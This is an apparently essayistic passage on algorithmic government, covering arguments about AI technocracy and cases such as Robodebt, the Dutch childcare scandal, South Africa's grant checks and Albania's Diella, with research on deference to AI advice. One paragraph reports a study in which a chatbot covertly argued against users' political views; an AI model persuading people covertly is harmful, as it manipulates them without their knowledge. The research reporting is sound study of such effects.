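Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity isn't wrong in itself and makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of the duties their rulers owe them. Because algorithms don't seem to be bound by those duties in the relevant way, Volkov concludes that critics need new grounds for calling algocracy illegitimate. Critics may find those grounds in the duties of the people who put the algorithm in charge, since the council that gave a machine power over the tenant's rent owes her something even if the machine does not.

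### When nobody is in a position to object

People might be unable to challenge an AI even if it explains its reasoning well. If everyone believes that it reasons far better than any human, a tenant who finds a flaw in its argument has to consider that she probably misunderstood it, and the official who reads her letter has to consider the same.

Suppose the machine gets 100 out of 10,000 cases wrong. All 100 of those people object, and so do 990 of the 9,900 people it treated correctly. About one objection in eleven is sound, so an official who rejects every objection unread will be right 91 per cent of the time but will never correct an error. Checking the files would reveal these mistakes, but no file would show that the machine had weighed one group's loss against another's wrongly. Officials can then dismiss any criticism on the grounds that the machine is superintelligent, and their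 deference is blind even if they had good reasons to start deferring.

AI tools that summarise public opinion pose a related danger. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that there is no pre-existing collective will for a procedure to measure, only more or less reasonable representations of one. They want people to treat such summaries as compasses that show possible directions, and warn against using them to make binding decisions. They cite Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a computer briefly interviews one citizen a year and then decides who should run the country. Even if the computer always picked the candidate who would have won an election, the rest of the population would have no occasion to think about the choice or change their minds.

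### The magical decision box

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who later helped write the complaint about loose talk of "democratic" AI, defends giving AI the power to make some policies in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020). He argues that politics exists first to settle a society's fundamental values, and that the society should then adopt whatever policies serve those values best. If AI becomes better than people at finding such policies, as he thinks it may in certain areas, it should have the power to make them, while people still choose the values. Sætra imagines a society that finds a box of unknown origin. Given a goal, the box produces better policies than human experts do. Nobody has found a major error in its work, and nobody can discover how it reasons. He calls the defence shallow because it holds only if it survives five objections, and he says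 that the AI of 2020 couldn't do the job.

One objection, which goes back to Aristotle, is that people need to take part in politics to live a full life. Sætra replies that scholars also read Aristotle as favouring withdrawal from politics, that most citizens take little part in politics now, and that debates about basic values might attract more of them than debates about tax schedules. This is a fair answer about how people spend their time, but it is a weaker answer for people who seldom use their political rights and would still mind losing them, as many non-voters presumably would.

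He words the next objection as a prediction that people won't regard a government as legitimate unless they participate in it. He replies that everyone would be equally free to debate values and equally excluded from making policy. He also points to WeBuildAI, a project in which the people affected by a food donation service helped design the algorithm that ran it. The service became more efficient, and people thought its results were fairer. He adds that Hobbes based legitimacy on security rather than participation. But Estlund's objection is a claim about who has the right to rule, which is different from a prediction about what people will think.

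Sætra thinks it would be absurd to ban computers from making any decisions that affect people's wellbeing, because the ban would cover even the systems that help a car to brake. A machine that can't be moral can't be corrupt either, which might be an advantage over some human politicians. Sætra's argument works against a total ban, but it doesn't rule out a narrower one on letting machines decide which citizens lose out when resources are scarce.

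On transparency, Sætra says we could judge the box by its results, as politicians judge economists whose methods they can't follow. If people could understand every step, they wouldn't need the box. Danaher had already rejected this kind of comparison, arguing that an existing problem doesn't excuse a worse one. Judging by results also requires agreement about which results are good, and a council may not agree if evictions fell while overcrowding rose.

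The last objection is that nobody answers for the machine's errors. Sætra suggests holding its producers legally responsible, or setting up a human council to supervise it. Liability would let a wrongly evicted family sue the producers but not vote them out. A council could give the family someone to vote out, if its members understood enough to supervise the machine, and Sætra accepts that the public would first have to be educated for this role.

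His other conditions are democratic control over fundamental values, monitoring for bias, and a working backup in case the system fails or people want to scale it down. He mentions that the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted many models that had learned from normal behaviour. He also worries about the people who build the machine, most of whom want to make a profit. He thinks that if the machine had no human makers, no group would have a reason to object to its rule.

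The argument depends mostly on the condition about values, which is harder to meet than it looks. A society could vote to "protect the poor" and leave the rest to the box, but that instruction doesn't settle the value of *ε*, and similar choices keep arising within the policies. Either people keep making those choices, and the box has much less power than Sætra describes, or the box makes them and people set only the general goal. Sætra notes that technical questions are also political. According to a University of Oslo page about a later talk, he argues that if human involvement in politics really matters to us, we may need new and stronger defences of it.

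### Judges and central bankers

Defenders of machine government can point out that democracies already give unelected officials a lot of power. A central bank's interest rates affect who can afford a home, and judges regularly overrule ministers. If that is legitimate, it seems arbitrary to object to a machine that does the same work better. Whether the comparison holds depends on the terms on which power is delegated.

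| | Who sets the goal? | Who can take the power back? | Who answers questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England setting interest rates | The Treasury, which sets the inflation target | Parliament, by ordinary law | The governor, before a committee of MPs |
| English court applying a statute | Parliament, in the statute | Parliament, by changing the law | The judge, in a written judgment open to appeal |
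| Machine applying an *ε* that a council adopted | The council | The council, if it can still do the work without the machine | The councillors |
| Machine choosing the principle itself | The machine, and whoever trained it | Nobody, unless the handoff provides for it | The machine, and perhaps nobody who can judge its answers |

The comparison with the Bank of England supports a machine that applies the council's number. It gives much less support to a machine that chooses the number, because Parliament didn't ask the Bank to decide what the economy should aim for. Advocates of a full handoff want something closer to the second machine.

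Real institutions don't fit the table neatly. The European Central Bank chose its own 2 per cent target under a treaty that refers only to price stability, and changing the treaty would require every member state to agree. Americans can overturn the Supreme Court's reading of their constitution only by amending it or by waiting for the court to change its mind. But people criticise both institutions for these features, so they are weak precedents for a machine with even fewer checks. Judges and central bankers also live under the laws and prices they influence. Sætra's own view, given on the podcast Pondering AI, is that democracies always contain some technocracy but should be wary of going "all out".

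### Would people accept it?

In *Ruled by Robots* (2024), Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan ran an online experiment in which participants could choose either a person or an algorithm to redistribute earnings. More than 60 per cent preferred the algorithm, and worry about human bias didn't explain the preference. Yet participants viewed the decisions more favourably when a person had made them. Their ratings depended mainly on their own material interests and their ideas of fairness. They tolerated decisions that departed from their ideals for a recognisable reason, but reacted very badly to ones that fitted no principle of fairness. A city whose residents had voted for an algorithm might therefore still face a lot of anger over its decisions.

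The machine's role matters too. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) notes that people generally resist letting AI make moral decisions, then tests how they respond when it upholds moral rules that somebody else has already settled. Across five studies, people rated AI above humans in this role because they thought it had no ulterior motives. The research is about consumers and companies, so it may not carry over to tenants and councils. Still, it is consistent with the distinction between applying a principle and choosing one.

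None of this shows that machine rule would be legitimate, because public acceptance is different from legitimacy. Most people in a town might be content with a mayor who had rigged the election, and furious with a court that freed a guilty man on a sound point of law. For Arneson, acceptance matters as far as it affects the consequences, for instance because people obey rules more readily when they like the source. Estlund's test depends on what every qualified person could accept, and a poll in which 60 per cent say yes doesn't establish that.

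### What a better machine would change

Some of the objections are about ability, and a good enough machine would remove them. One is Brennan's complaint about incompetent rulers. Another comes from Peter. Her *Political Authority and Expertise* argues, against Estlund, that expertise can be a ground of political authority. Peter still wants rulers to be accountable, because political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has sufficiently robust expertise. A machine with that expertise would weaken this reason for accountability, at least where people could confirm its expertise. A better reasoner might also be less opaque, since it could be better at explaining itself.

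A machine's greater ability doesn't settle who chose its goal, who can dismiss it, or who must answer to a family it wrongly evicted. Estlund's objection also still applies to questions of value, because even if the machine had a record of accurate forecasts, reasonable people could disagree about whose loss matters more, and so about whether to trust the machine's judgment on that question.

Contesting a decision would probably get harder as the machine improved. Suppose that in the example of the 10,000 cases it made ten errors instead of 100, and a tenth of the people it treated correctly still objected. Only about one objection in a hundred would then be sound. Far fewer people would be treated unjustly, but each of them would find it much harder to get anyone to listen.

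## What has happened when governments let machines allocate?

Governments have let software settle claims like the tenant's for more than a decade, but hardly any of it reasons about fairness. Most of it matches records, adds up risk scores or compares a payment with a limit. The best-documented systems are the ones that ended up before a court or an inquiry, so they show how automation goes wrong but don't reliably show how often it does.

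### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare, and for years it used a self-learning risk model to select claims for staff to check for fraud. *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the government presented the model as replacing officials' discretion with objective scores. In practice, the model treated dual nationality and low income as signs of deceit.

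The software helped choose whom to suspect, but the penalty came from the law and the tax authority's strict reading of it. Parents who couldn't prove they had paid a few hundred euros of the costs themselves might have to repay a whole year's benefit. In a 2026 opinion article, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister, write that roughly 35,000 families were wrongly accused. Parents received demands for tens of thousands of euros they didn't owe, some families lost their homes, and more than 2,000 children went into state care.

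A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax authority, but also parliament for passing such a harsh law and the administrative courts for upholding it. Mark Rutte's government resigned the next month, and the state promised wronged families at least €30,000 each.

If the model had picked families at random, the same penalty would still have ruined people for small mistakes. The risk scores added a second injustice by sending investigators mainly to families with foreign ties and little money.

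### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for welfare overpayments without machine learning, by comparing the income people had reported each fortnight with their tax records. Tax records give a total for the year, so the software spread that total evenly over 26 fortnights.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income while she was on benefits. Her A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the full year. The software would count A$1,000 as undeclared income in every fortnight for which she claimed.

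Before the scheme, staff would usually have asked her employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, she had to find them herself, sometimes years later, and if she couldn't, the averaged figure stood. The government wanted to save money. Between 2015 and 2019, according to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, the scheme pursued 433,000 people for A$1.7 billion. Mothers later testified that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices they had no way to challenge.

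The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated that way was unlawful, and later refunded the money. A Royal Commission, the country's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had doubted the method's legality in 2014, before the scheme began, but that the cabinet nevertheless received a proposal stating that no change in the law was needed.

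Arkansas and Idaho used algorithms instead of nurses to assess how much home care disabled people needed. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh report that people with conditions such as cerebral palsy and quadriplegia lost 20 to 50 per cent of their care, and that courts eventually stopped both states from using the systems.

### South Africa's relief grant

In May 2020, during the pandemic, South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant for adults who couldn't support themselves. It paid R350 a month and now pays R370, or about US$23. *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), a High Court judgment on a challenge to the rules, describes how the system developed.

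Since April 2022, people have had to apply online. Software checks each applicant against government databases, including those of taxpayers, students and the unemployed, and checks how much money entered the applicant's bank account that month. Under the 2022 rules, the bank check was decisive when the two conflicted. The rules also cut the income limit from R595 a month to R350, but another legal challenge soon got it raised to R624.

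Between March and April 2022, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the drop in recipients to the new digital process, whereas Twala attributes it to stricter eligibility criteria. Approvals were about 69 per cent of applications in both months, so the drop came from fewer people applying rather than from the software refusing a larger share. Some of those who didn't apply probably knew they were over the new limit, and others may have had no way to apply online, but the totals don't show how many people were in each group.

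The checks also overstated people's incomes. According to Wits University's article, any bank deposit could count as income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. The organisations that brought the case also complained that the bank check counted money twice when relatives shared it. For example, if a mother receives R1,000 and passes R640 to her adult son, both have deposits above the R624 limit, though they have only R1,000 between them, an average of R500 each.

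Researchers at the University of Cape Town estimated in 2021 that out-of-date records caused the system to reject 35 per cent of the people who qualified, or about 4.5 million out of 13 million. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the challengers' lawyer told the appeal court in 2026 that database errors might wrongly exclude up to 33 per cent of applicants. The second figure is a share of all applicants, so it implies an even higher error rate among those who qualify. The challengers presented both figures to the courts, but a lawyer for another organisation said both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable.

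The challengers' lawyer also said that people file about a million appeals a month and that 99 per cent fail. A wrongly rejected applicant will usually lose again, because appeals rely on the same kinds of records and the rules barred applicants from submitting new evidence. The high failure rate therefore doesn't show that nearly all the appeals were unfounded. The government says that applicants learn why they failed and can update the relevant database. But this means getting another agency to correct its records, which may be hard for an applicant who doesn't own a phone.

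The minister responsible for the grant sets its rules, but needs the Treasury's agreement. The government estimated that about 18.3 million people might qualify, but the 2024/25 budget covered only about 8 million. The challengers argued that the department had openly admitted designing the barriers to keep the number of recipients within its budget. The Treasury described the barriers as safeguards against fraud and said that those who passed the bank test would clearly be the neediest. Either way, so large a shortfall means that some people must go without. The system excluded some people because they had no internet access, had old records or had recently borrowed from a neighbour, which are not grounds for exclusion under any of the main principles of fairness.

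In January 2025, Twala found several of the rules unconstitutional, including the online-only application and the automated checks. The government had already conceded that the appeal process was too narrow. The court also told the government to accept applications in person and to raise both the grant and the income limit over time. According to the Institute for Economic Justice, one of the two organisations that brought the case, Twala sharply criticised the Treasury for imposing unlawful requirements to limit spending.

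The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*, reports that one judge asked whether "people without the means to even buy a cellphone" should have to apply online. The Treasury warned that expanding the grant as the High Court ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. According to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*, the court had not ruled by late November, and the government had put off its plans for a permanent income grant until the ruling.

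The government's best argument is about scale. Its lawyer said the online system reaches 15 million people a month, which its staff could never do by hand. If that's true, there wouldn't be enough caseworkers to replace automation, and some people who now receive money might get nothing. But scale doesn't justify every feature of the system, since an office can process claims automatically and still accept a bank statement as evidence on appeal.

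The Global Center on AI Governance, which joined the case to advise the court, argued that people refused money they need to survive are owed "individualised, intelligible reasons". A language model could write millions of such explanations cheaply, but they would help an applicant only if they named the deposit or record that had counted against her, and if someone would consider her reply, for example that the deposit was a loan.

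### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a cabinet minister. Diella, depicted as an animated woman in traditional dress, had started as an assistant on the government's website for documents and services. Reuters (2025) reported that it would manage and award all public tenders. Dawn's *Albania names AI generated minister to avoid corruption* (2025) quotes Rama's promise that the tenders would be "100-percent corruption-free". Tenders allocate public money to companies rather than households, but they raise the same question of whether a machine should choose.

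The case for Diella was that it would be impartial. Rama calls Albania a country of cousins, where everybody knows somebody. In a speech shown on a screen in parliament, the avatar said it had no relatives to favour and no friends to give contracts to, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa*.

The government gave away less power than the announcement suggested. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* reports that a decree of 19 September made Rama responsible for the virtual ministry. El País quotes Rama as saying that the government wasn't delegating final decisions.

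In December 2025, Tirana Times (2025) reported that the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella were under house arrest. Prosecutors suspected them of belonging to a criminal group that rigged tenders. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that by August 2026 both faced charges but neither had been indicted. It adds that the contracts under suspicion didn't include Diella's development.

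The accusations are unproven, but they point to a gap in the argument from impartiality. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* reports that prosecutors suspect the two officials of favouring certain companies through unlawfully set criteria. If somebody writes a specification that only one company can meet, even an impartial evaluator will give that company the contract.

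The government has also given conflicting dates for when AI will start work on tenders. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a government statement from September 2026, sets a target of autumn 2027. In October 2026, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported the same minister as saying it would begin that autumn.

In November, Rama announced that the government was ready to start building the new procurement system. Diella would gather companies' paperwork from more than 40 public registers and oversee work such as drafting specifications and examining bids. But the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* states that people will still make the decisions. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, and said that anyone with concerns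 could check the process by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning".

More than a year after the promise, there is no sign that Diella has awarded a contract. It still helps people with online services and has helped issue more than 160,000 documents, according to 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Rama's own figures suggest that ordinary reform had already made procurement much more competitive. The share of procedures without open competition fell from 31 per cent in 2012 to 2.4 per cent in 2025, before AI had any role in awarding contracts.

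### Half of a government in two years

The United Arab Emirates has a far larger plan. In April 2026, its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that within two years half of government services and operations would run on AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh called the plan reckless. They imagined a single mother whose childcare benefit stops because an agent flagged her bank activity, and who is then passed from one automated appeal system to another while her rent falls due.

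Most of the services that agents have taken over so far are much duller. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), from the state news agency, describes automatic renewal of licences and medical appointments in Abu Dhabi and an agent in Ajman that renews trade licences. Dubai's electricity and water authority counts 16 of its 21 services as autonomous, but 13 of those 16 rely on one system for reconciling payments. A government can therefore get far towards a target of 50 per cent without handing over any difficult decisions.

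The minister of state for AI, Omar Al Olama, said in October that officials had assessed every service and ruled out about 30 per cent as too risky. According to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*, each federal agent must connect to a system that logs its actions, and Al Olama called any effect on a person's livelihood "a red line". Taken literally, that would bar agents from handling benefits like the one in Ramos and Stojmenova Duh's example. That limit may be hard to keep. The government has already launched agents for tax auditing and procurement, and a shopkeeper whose licence renewal fails may have to close the shop.

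On 25 November the cabinet approved a strategy with the same 50 per cent target and set March 2027 as the launch date for Mira, an assistant for all government services. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) lists targets for speed, staff training, secure infrastructure and accuracy, but none for how easily people can get a wrong decision reversed.

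### A language model that sorted contracts

In early 2025, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to review their contracts and cut costs. An engineer from its cost-cutting team, DOGE, wrote a program that used a language model to read Department of Veterans Affairs contracts and label as "munchable" those it classified as dispensable. The investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the code and described it that June.

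The model read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It was instructed to keep contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag work that the department could do itself, but it had little information about what the department's staff could do. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000.

The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them. One paid for the upkeep of a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. People reviewed contracts before cancelling them, so it isn't clear how many the department would have kept without the program. The engineer told ProPublica that nobody should simply run the code and follow its output.

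The model was cheap and already out of date. A current one could read each contract in full and would probably identify its price correctly. But someone would still have to tell it how much future cancer treatments matter compared with savings today, or it would have to decide that itself. Of these systems, this one came closest to judging what public money is for, but its instructions barely covered that question.

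### Amsterdam's careful trial

Amsterdam tried to avoid another childcare scandal when it built Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of it in 2025. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, left out nationality and gender, and let its developers see how much each fact added to a score. The city consulted outside experts and a council representing welfare recipients, and the council opposed the project.

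In early tests, the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than those with it, even though nationality wasn't among the 15 facts. The developers changed the weights of cases in the training data, and the difference shrank. In 2023, they tried the model on real applications for about three months. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city dropped it.

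Amsterdam's trial succeeded even though the model failed, because the city compared the software with its own staff before relying on it. Australia never did this with Robodebt. Amsterdam learned that a correction that worked on old files could fail on new ones, and it lost a few years of work instead of issuing thousands of wrongful debts.

Even if the model had passed, the welfare recipients' objections would still have needed an answer. O’Sullivan argues that a system can have equal error rates across groups and still be "predatory" if its purpose is punitive. Whether the city should investigate poor families so heavily is a question about its goal, which can't be settled by testing the model's accuracy or by investigating these families at the same rate whatever their ethnicity.

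### Would a better reasoner have helped?

People who distrust machines often cite Robodebt, which divided a year's income by 26. That calculation isn't moral reasoning, good or bad. South Africa's system compares deposits with a limit, and the Dutch model estimated risk. Politicians and officials had chosen what these systems were for. None of the systems had to decide whether a large loss to one family is worse than a small loss to each of many, so their failures are weak evidence about how a machine would answer that question.

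A capable language model would probably have caught some of the errors. If an official had asked one whether average income proves that a person was overpaid, it would have given the example of someone who worked for half the year. But government lawyers raised doubts about Robodebt without stopping it, and more good advice might not have stopped it either.

Supporters of a handoff might argue that a machine with real authority could have refused to send the notices. That depends on who configures the machine, and a government that wants savings badly enough to ignore its lawyers is unlikely to install a system that can overrule it. Current models might not refuse anyway. In tests by Pattison and colleagues, they often discussed what was wrong with a rule but still declined to help anyone get round it.

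The cases are much stronger evidence about what happens after a mistake. Robodebt's error affected people all over Australia, and the scheme ran for years before the government abandoned it. An error in a shared model would similarly affect every council that used it. Better reasoning would make such mistakes rarer, but any that remained would spread just as far.

In Australia and South Africa, the person with the least information had to prove the computer wrong. O'Sullivan sees the same pattern in automated decisions generally. The burden of proof comes from the rules around the software, so a government could reverse it without improving the software, for instance by continuing to pay until an official has confirmed the error. Some people would then receive money they weren't due. In South Africa, a wrong payment costs the state R370, while a wrong refusal can deprive someone of a month's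 food, so a government that put the worst off first would accept a good many wrong payments to avoid one wrong refusal. Who should lose out when the system makes a mistake is a question of distributive justice, and these governments mostly decided it should be the claimant.

It's harder to say whether automation made things worse overall. Caseworkers make mistakes and have prejudices too, and Amsterdam is the only one of these governments known to have compared its staff with the software beforehand. Scandals also attract more study than systems that work. Abu Dhabi's main services platform has completed more than 1.9 million cases through conversational AI, according to WAM, and most of them may have gone well. But courts, journalists and members of parliament who could challenge the government exposed the Dutch and Australian failures. Where such people have less freedom, as in the Emirates,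 the absence of a scandal is weaker evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

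## Does giving a human the final say solve the problem?

Albania's government once said that Diella, an AI system, would decide public tenders, but it now says that people will. Most governments that use AI offer the same compromise, with the AI advising and a person deciding. The person can catch the AI's mistakes, and the public has someone to blame. But this protects people only if the person deciding would sometimes disagree with the AI and has the power to overrule it.

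### How far people follow moral advice

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, ran three experiments in Britain using everyday dilemmas. In one, someone agrees to sell an uncle a laptop for $200, then finds they could get $300 for it online. Participants marked what the seller should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one.

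In the first experiment, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o had written all of it, but some participants believed it came from a philosopher. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read generous advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the machine, yet their belief about who wrote the advice had no detectable effect on their answers.

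The second experiment tested whether people discount an adviser that has just given nonsensical answers. Its 490 participants answered a dilemma, asked a chatbot called AdviceAI some questions of their own, read its advice on the dilemma, and then answered the dilemma again. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to be useless for half of the participants. When one of them asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, the chatbot recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant.

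People noticed the difference, rating the useless chatbot's advice −33 on average and the useful one's 38, on a scale from −50 to 50. But both chatbots then gave the same sensible-sounding advice on the dilemma, and it shifted people's answers by similar amounts whichever one they had used.

That could be a good sign, since an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who makes it. The third experiment, with 663 people, suggests a less flattering explanation. This time the chatbot was always useful at first and always recommended the selfish option. One group read its usual reasons, another read only the recommendation padded with a neutral summary of the dilemma, and a third read absurd reasons, including the claim that laptops become sentient and may resent selling for only $200.

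The bare recommendation moved answers about 7 points towards selfishness. With the usual reasons, the shift was about 10 points, based on the published averages, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Reasons may help a little, but most of the effect came from the recommendation itself. The absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points away from selfishness, though Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted this and advise caution about it. They think people check whether advice "seems good enough" and follow it if nothing looks wrong.

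The stakes were low, and nobody had to defend an answer to the uncle. An official who must sign the letter might read more carefully, though one with a heavy workload might not. The second experiment also used only two dilemmas, which the researchers picked because advice had already changed people's answers to them.

### When the machine disagrees with everyone

Reasons mattered much more in a Russian experiment. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted Solomon Asch's conformity studies, in which people go along with a group that is plainly wrong. Of the 165 participants, a control group answered 18 trolley-style dilemmas without outside influence. The others heard someone or something else answer first, and on 12 of the dilemmas those answers went against the usual view.

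Some participants joined a video call with six actors, who all gave the same answer. Others heard what they believed was an AI, but was actually a researcher playing recordings in a synthetic voice. The supposed AI either gave only an answer or added a sentence or two of moral philosophy. On an index where lower numbers mean more conformity, participants scored 1.12 with the human group, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that didn't. The first two scores were statistically indistinguishable, and both showed clearly more conformity than the third.

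Participants also recorded each answer privately. In the human group, 56 per cent of the answers people gave aloud differed from what they wrote down, compared with 2.6 per cent for the AI that gave reasons. Venerina and colleagues, from a laboratory at the Russian bank Sberbank, infer that people only pretended to agree with the group but changed their minds for the AI. But people may also have pretended less with the AI because they felt no need to be polite to a machine. In interviews, some people who had heard the AI's reasons still felt that the decision was entirely their own.

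The two studies may have found different effects of giving reasons because their machines made different kinds of recommendation. In one, the machine recommended taking the higher price for a laptop, which is ordinary and hardly needs a defence. In the other, the machine contradicted nearly everybody, which made it look broken, and several participants who heard only its answers assumed that its developers hadn't finished training it. The same answers seemed respectable when they came with a little philosophical argument. If that is right, a model's explanation will influence an official most when its recommendation is strange, which is also when she most needs to be sceptical.

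A model that sets out to persuade can change people's minds far more than one that offers a few sentences. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and raised almost three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared open and hidden persuasion. Some of its 3,160 participants had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly.

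The small covert effect is reassuring about slow manipulation through everyday use, but less so about a slanted recommendation, which can change what a council does without changing anyone's political views. The larger effect is a problem for officials who try to be careful, because a councillor who doubts a plan will naturally ask the model to defend it, and that starts the kind of conversation that persuaded people most.

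### Assessors who could not change the result

In Australia's home care system, the human assessor has no power to disagree with the algorithms. Since November 2025, older people who want government-funded help at home have been interviewed by a trained assessor, who enters their answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets a funding level and another sets the applicant's priority in the queue. The department insists that the tool isn't AI, according to HelloCare (2025), and the national audit office (ANAO) describes the algorithm as rules-based in its *aged care single assessment system*.

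The eight funding levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. An error of one level can raise or lower someone's funding by about A$5,300 to A$20,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. Experts set the scoring by estimating how much support people would need based on their answers. There is no public evidence that anyone checked those estimates against the care people later needed.

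Guidance from May 2025 had let assessors adjust the results, and the software had buttons for doing so. The government removed that power before the launch, against expert advice, so that people with the same answers would get the same help. Assessors still decide what to enter, but Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* explains that they can't replace a result they consider clinically inappropriate. This gives an assessor who distrusts the algorithm a reason to exaggerate the answers she enters. The department would then have no record of her disagreement and couldn't learn from it.

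People made 989 requests for a review under the new system, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old one. According to Aged Care Guide, the department had closed 606 of them by early June. It upheld 92 results and changed or set aside 132, while many other requests lapsed because people withdrew them or had no legal standing. The department therefore changed or set aside about 59 per cent of the results it ruled on. People with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review, so the error rate across all assessments is unknown but probably much lower.

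On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, which the governing Labor party opposed. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that the bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority. The government offered its own changes that morning. Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* dismissed them as covering only "outlier" cases, but the Greens had co-sponsored the bill and so had an interest in making the offer look small.

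A Senate vote doesn't change the law by itself, and Labor controls the lower house. A Senate committee has also called for the law to change, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about the federal government, reported on 26 October that the department had run the system unreasonably. He also found that it had not complied with two recommendations from the Robodebt inquiry, on explaining automated decisions and on auditing them. The department pointed to 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions, but Anderson replied that these had involved earlier versions. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him as saying the department "did not, and may still not, understand" key parts of the legal framework it had created.

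The Ombudsman wants assessors to be able to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The government has so far promised a narrower option, a review route for exceptional circumstances. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that this route should open in January 2027 and that an independent review of the algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

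Funding is limited, and the department argues that standard rules share it consistently. In June, more than 106,000 people were waiting for the level of help they had been approved for. An assessor who raises one person's priority delays help for others she hasn't met. The Senate's bill would also let assessors correct underestimates but not overestimates, so every override would add to the demand on the same budget. The Ombudsman didn't test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right, so there is no evidence yet that assessors would do better overall. But assessors could override the algorithm without returning to guesswork if they had to record their reasons. A hundred overrides for people with the same disease would then show the department which rule to fix.

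By contrast, another Australian bill from 2026, on disability insurance, provides for computers to make "evaluative determinations". In their ordinary sense, those words cover judgments about a person as well as calculations.

### Deciding whom to investigate

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that helps choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, to review for fraud and error. Staff keep all their formal power. A member of staff reviews each selected claim and decides whether the payment should change.

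Being reviewed is itself a burden for many claimants. Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab say that only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error, so about four in five people reviewed go through an intrusive check for nothing. That figure is for the existing review programme, and the new model might improve on it. The Lab also says that the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from abroad. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, some of the model's criteria will stay secret so that fraudsters can't get round them.

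Careful staff can't correct a bias in who gets reviewed. Suppose two groups have 10,000 claimants each, and a fifth of the claims in both contain an error. The model sends staff 900 claims from the first group and 100 from the second. Staff judge every claim correctly and find 180 errors in the first group and 20 in the second. People in the first group are therefore nine times as likely to have their payments corrected, and 720 of them face a pointless review, compared with 80 in the second. If the department then trained the next model on the errors staff found in each group, that model would select even more claims from the first group.

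A reviewer can't see any of this from the files she is given. Someone would also have to review a random sample of claims and compare the results, which costs money and subjects more innocent people to checks.

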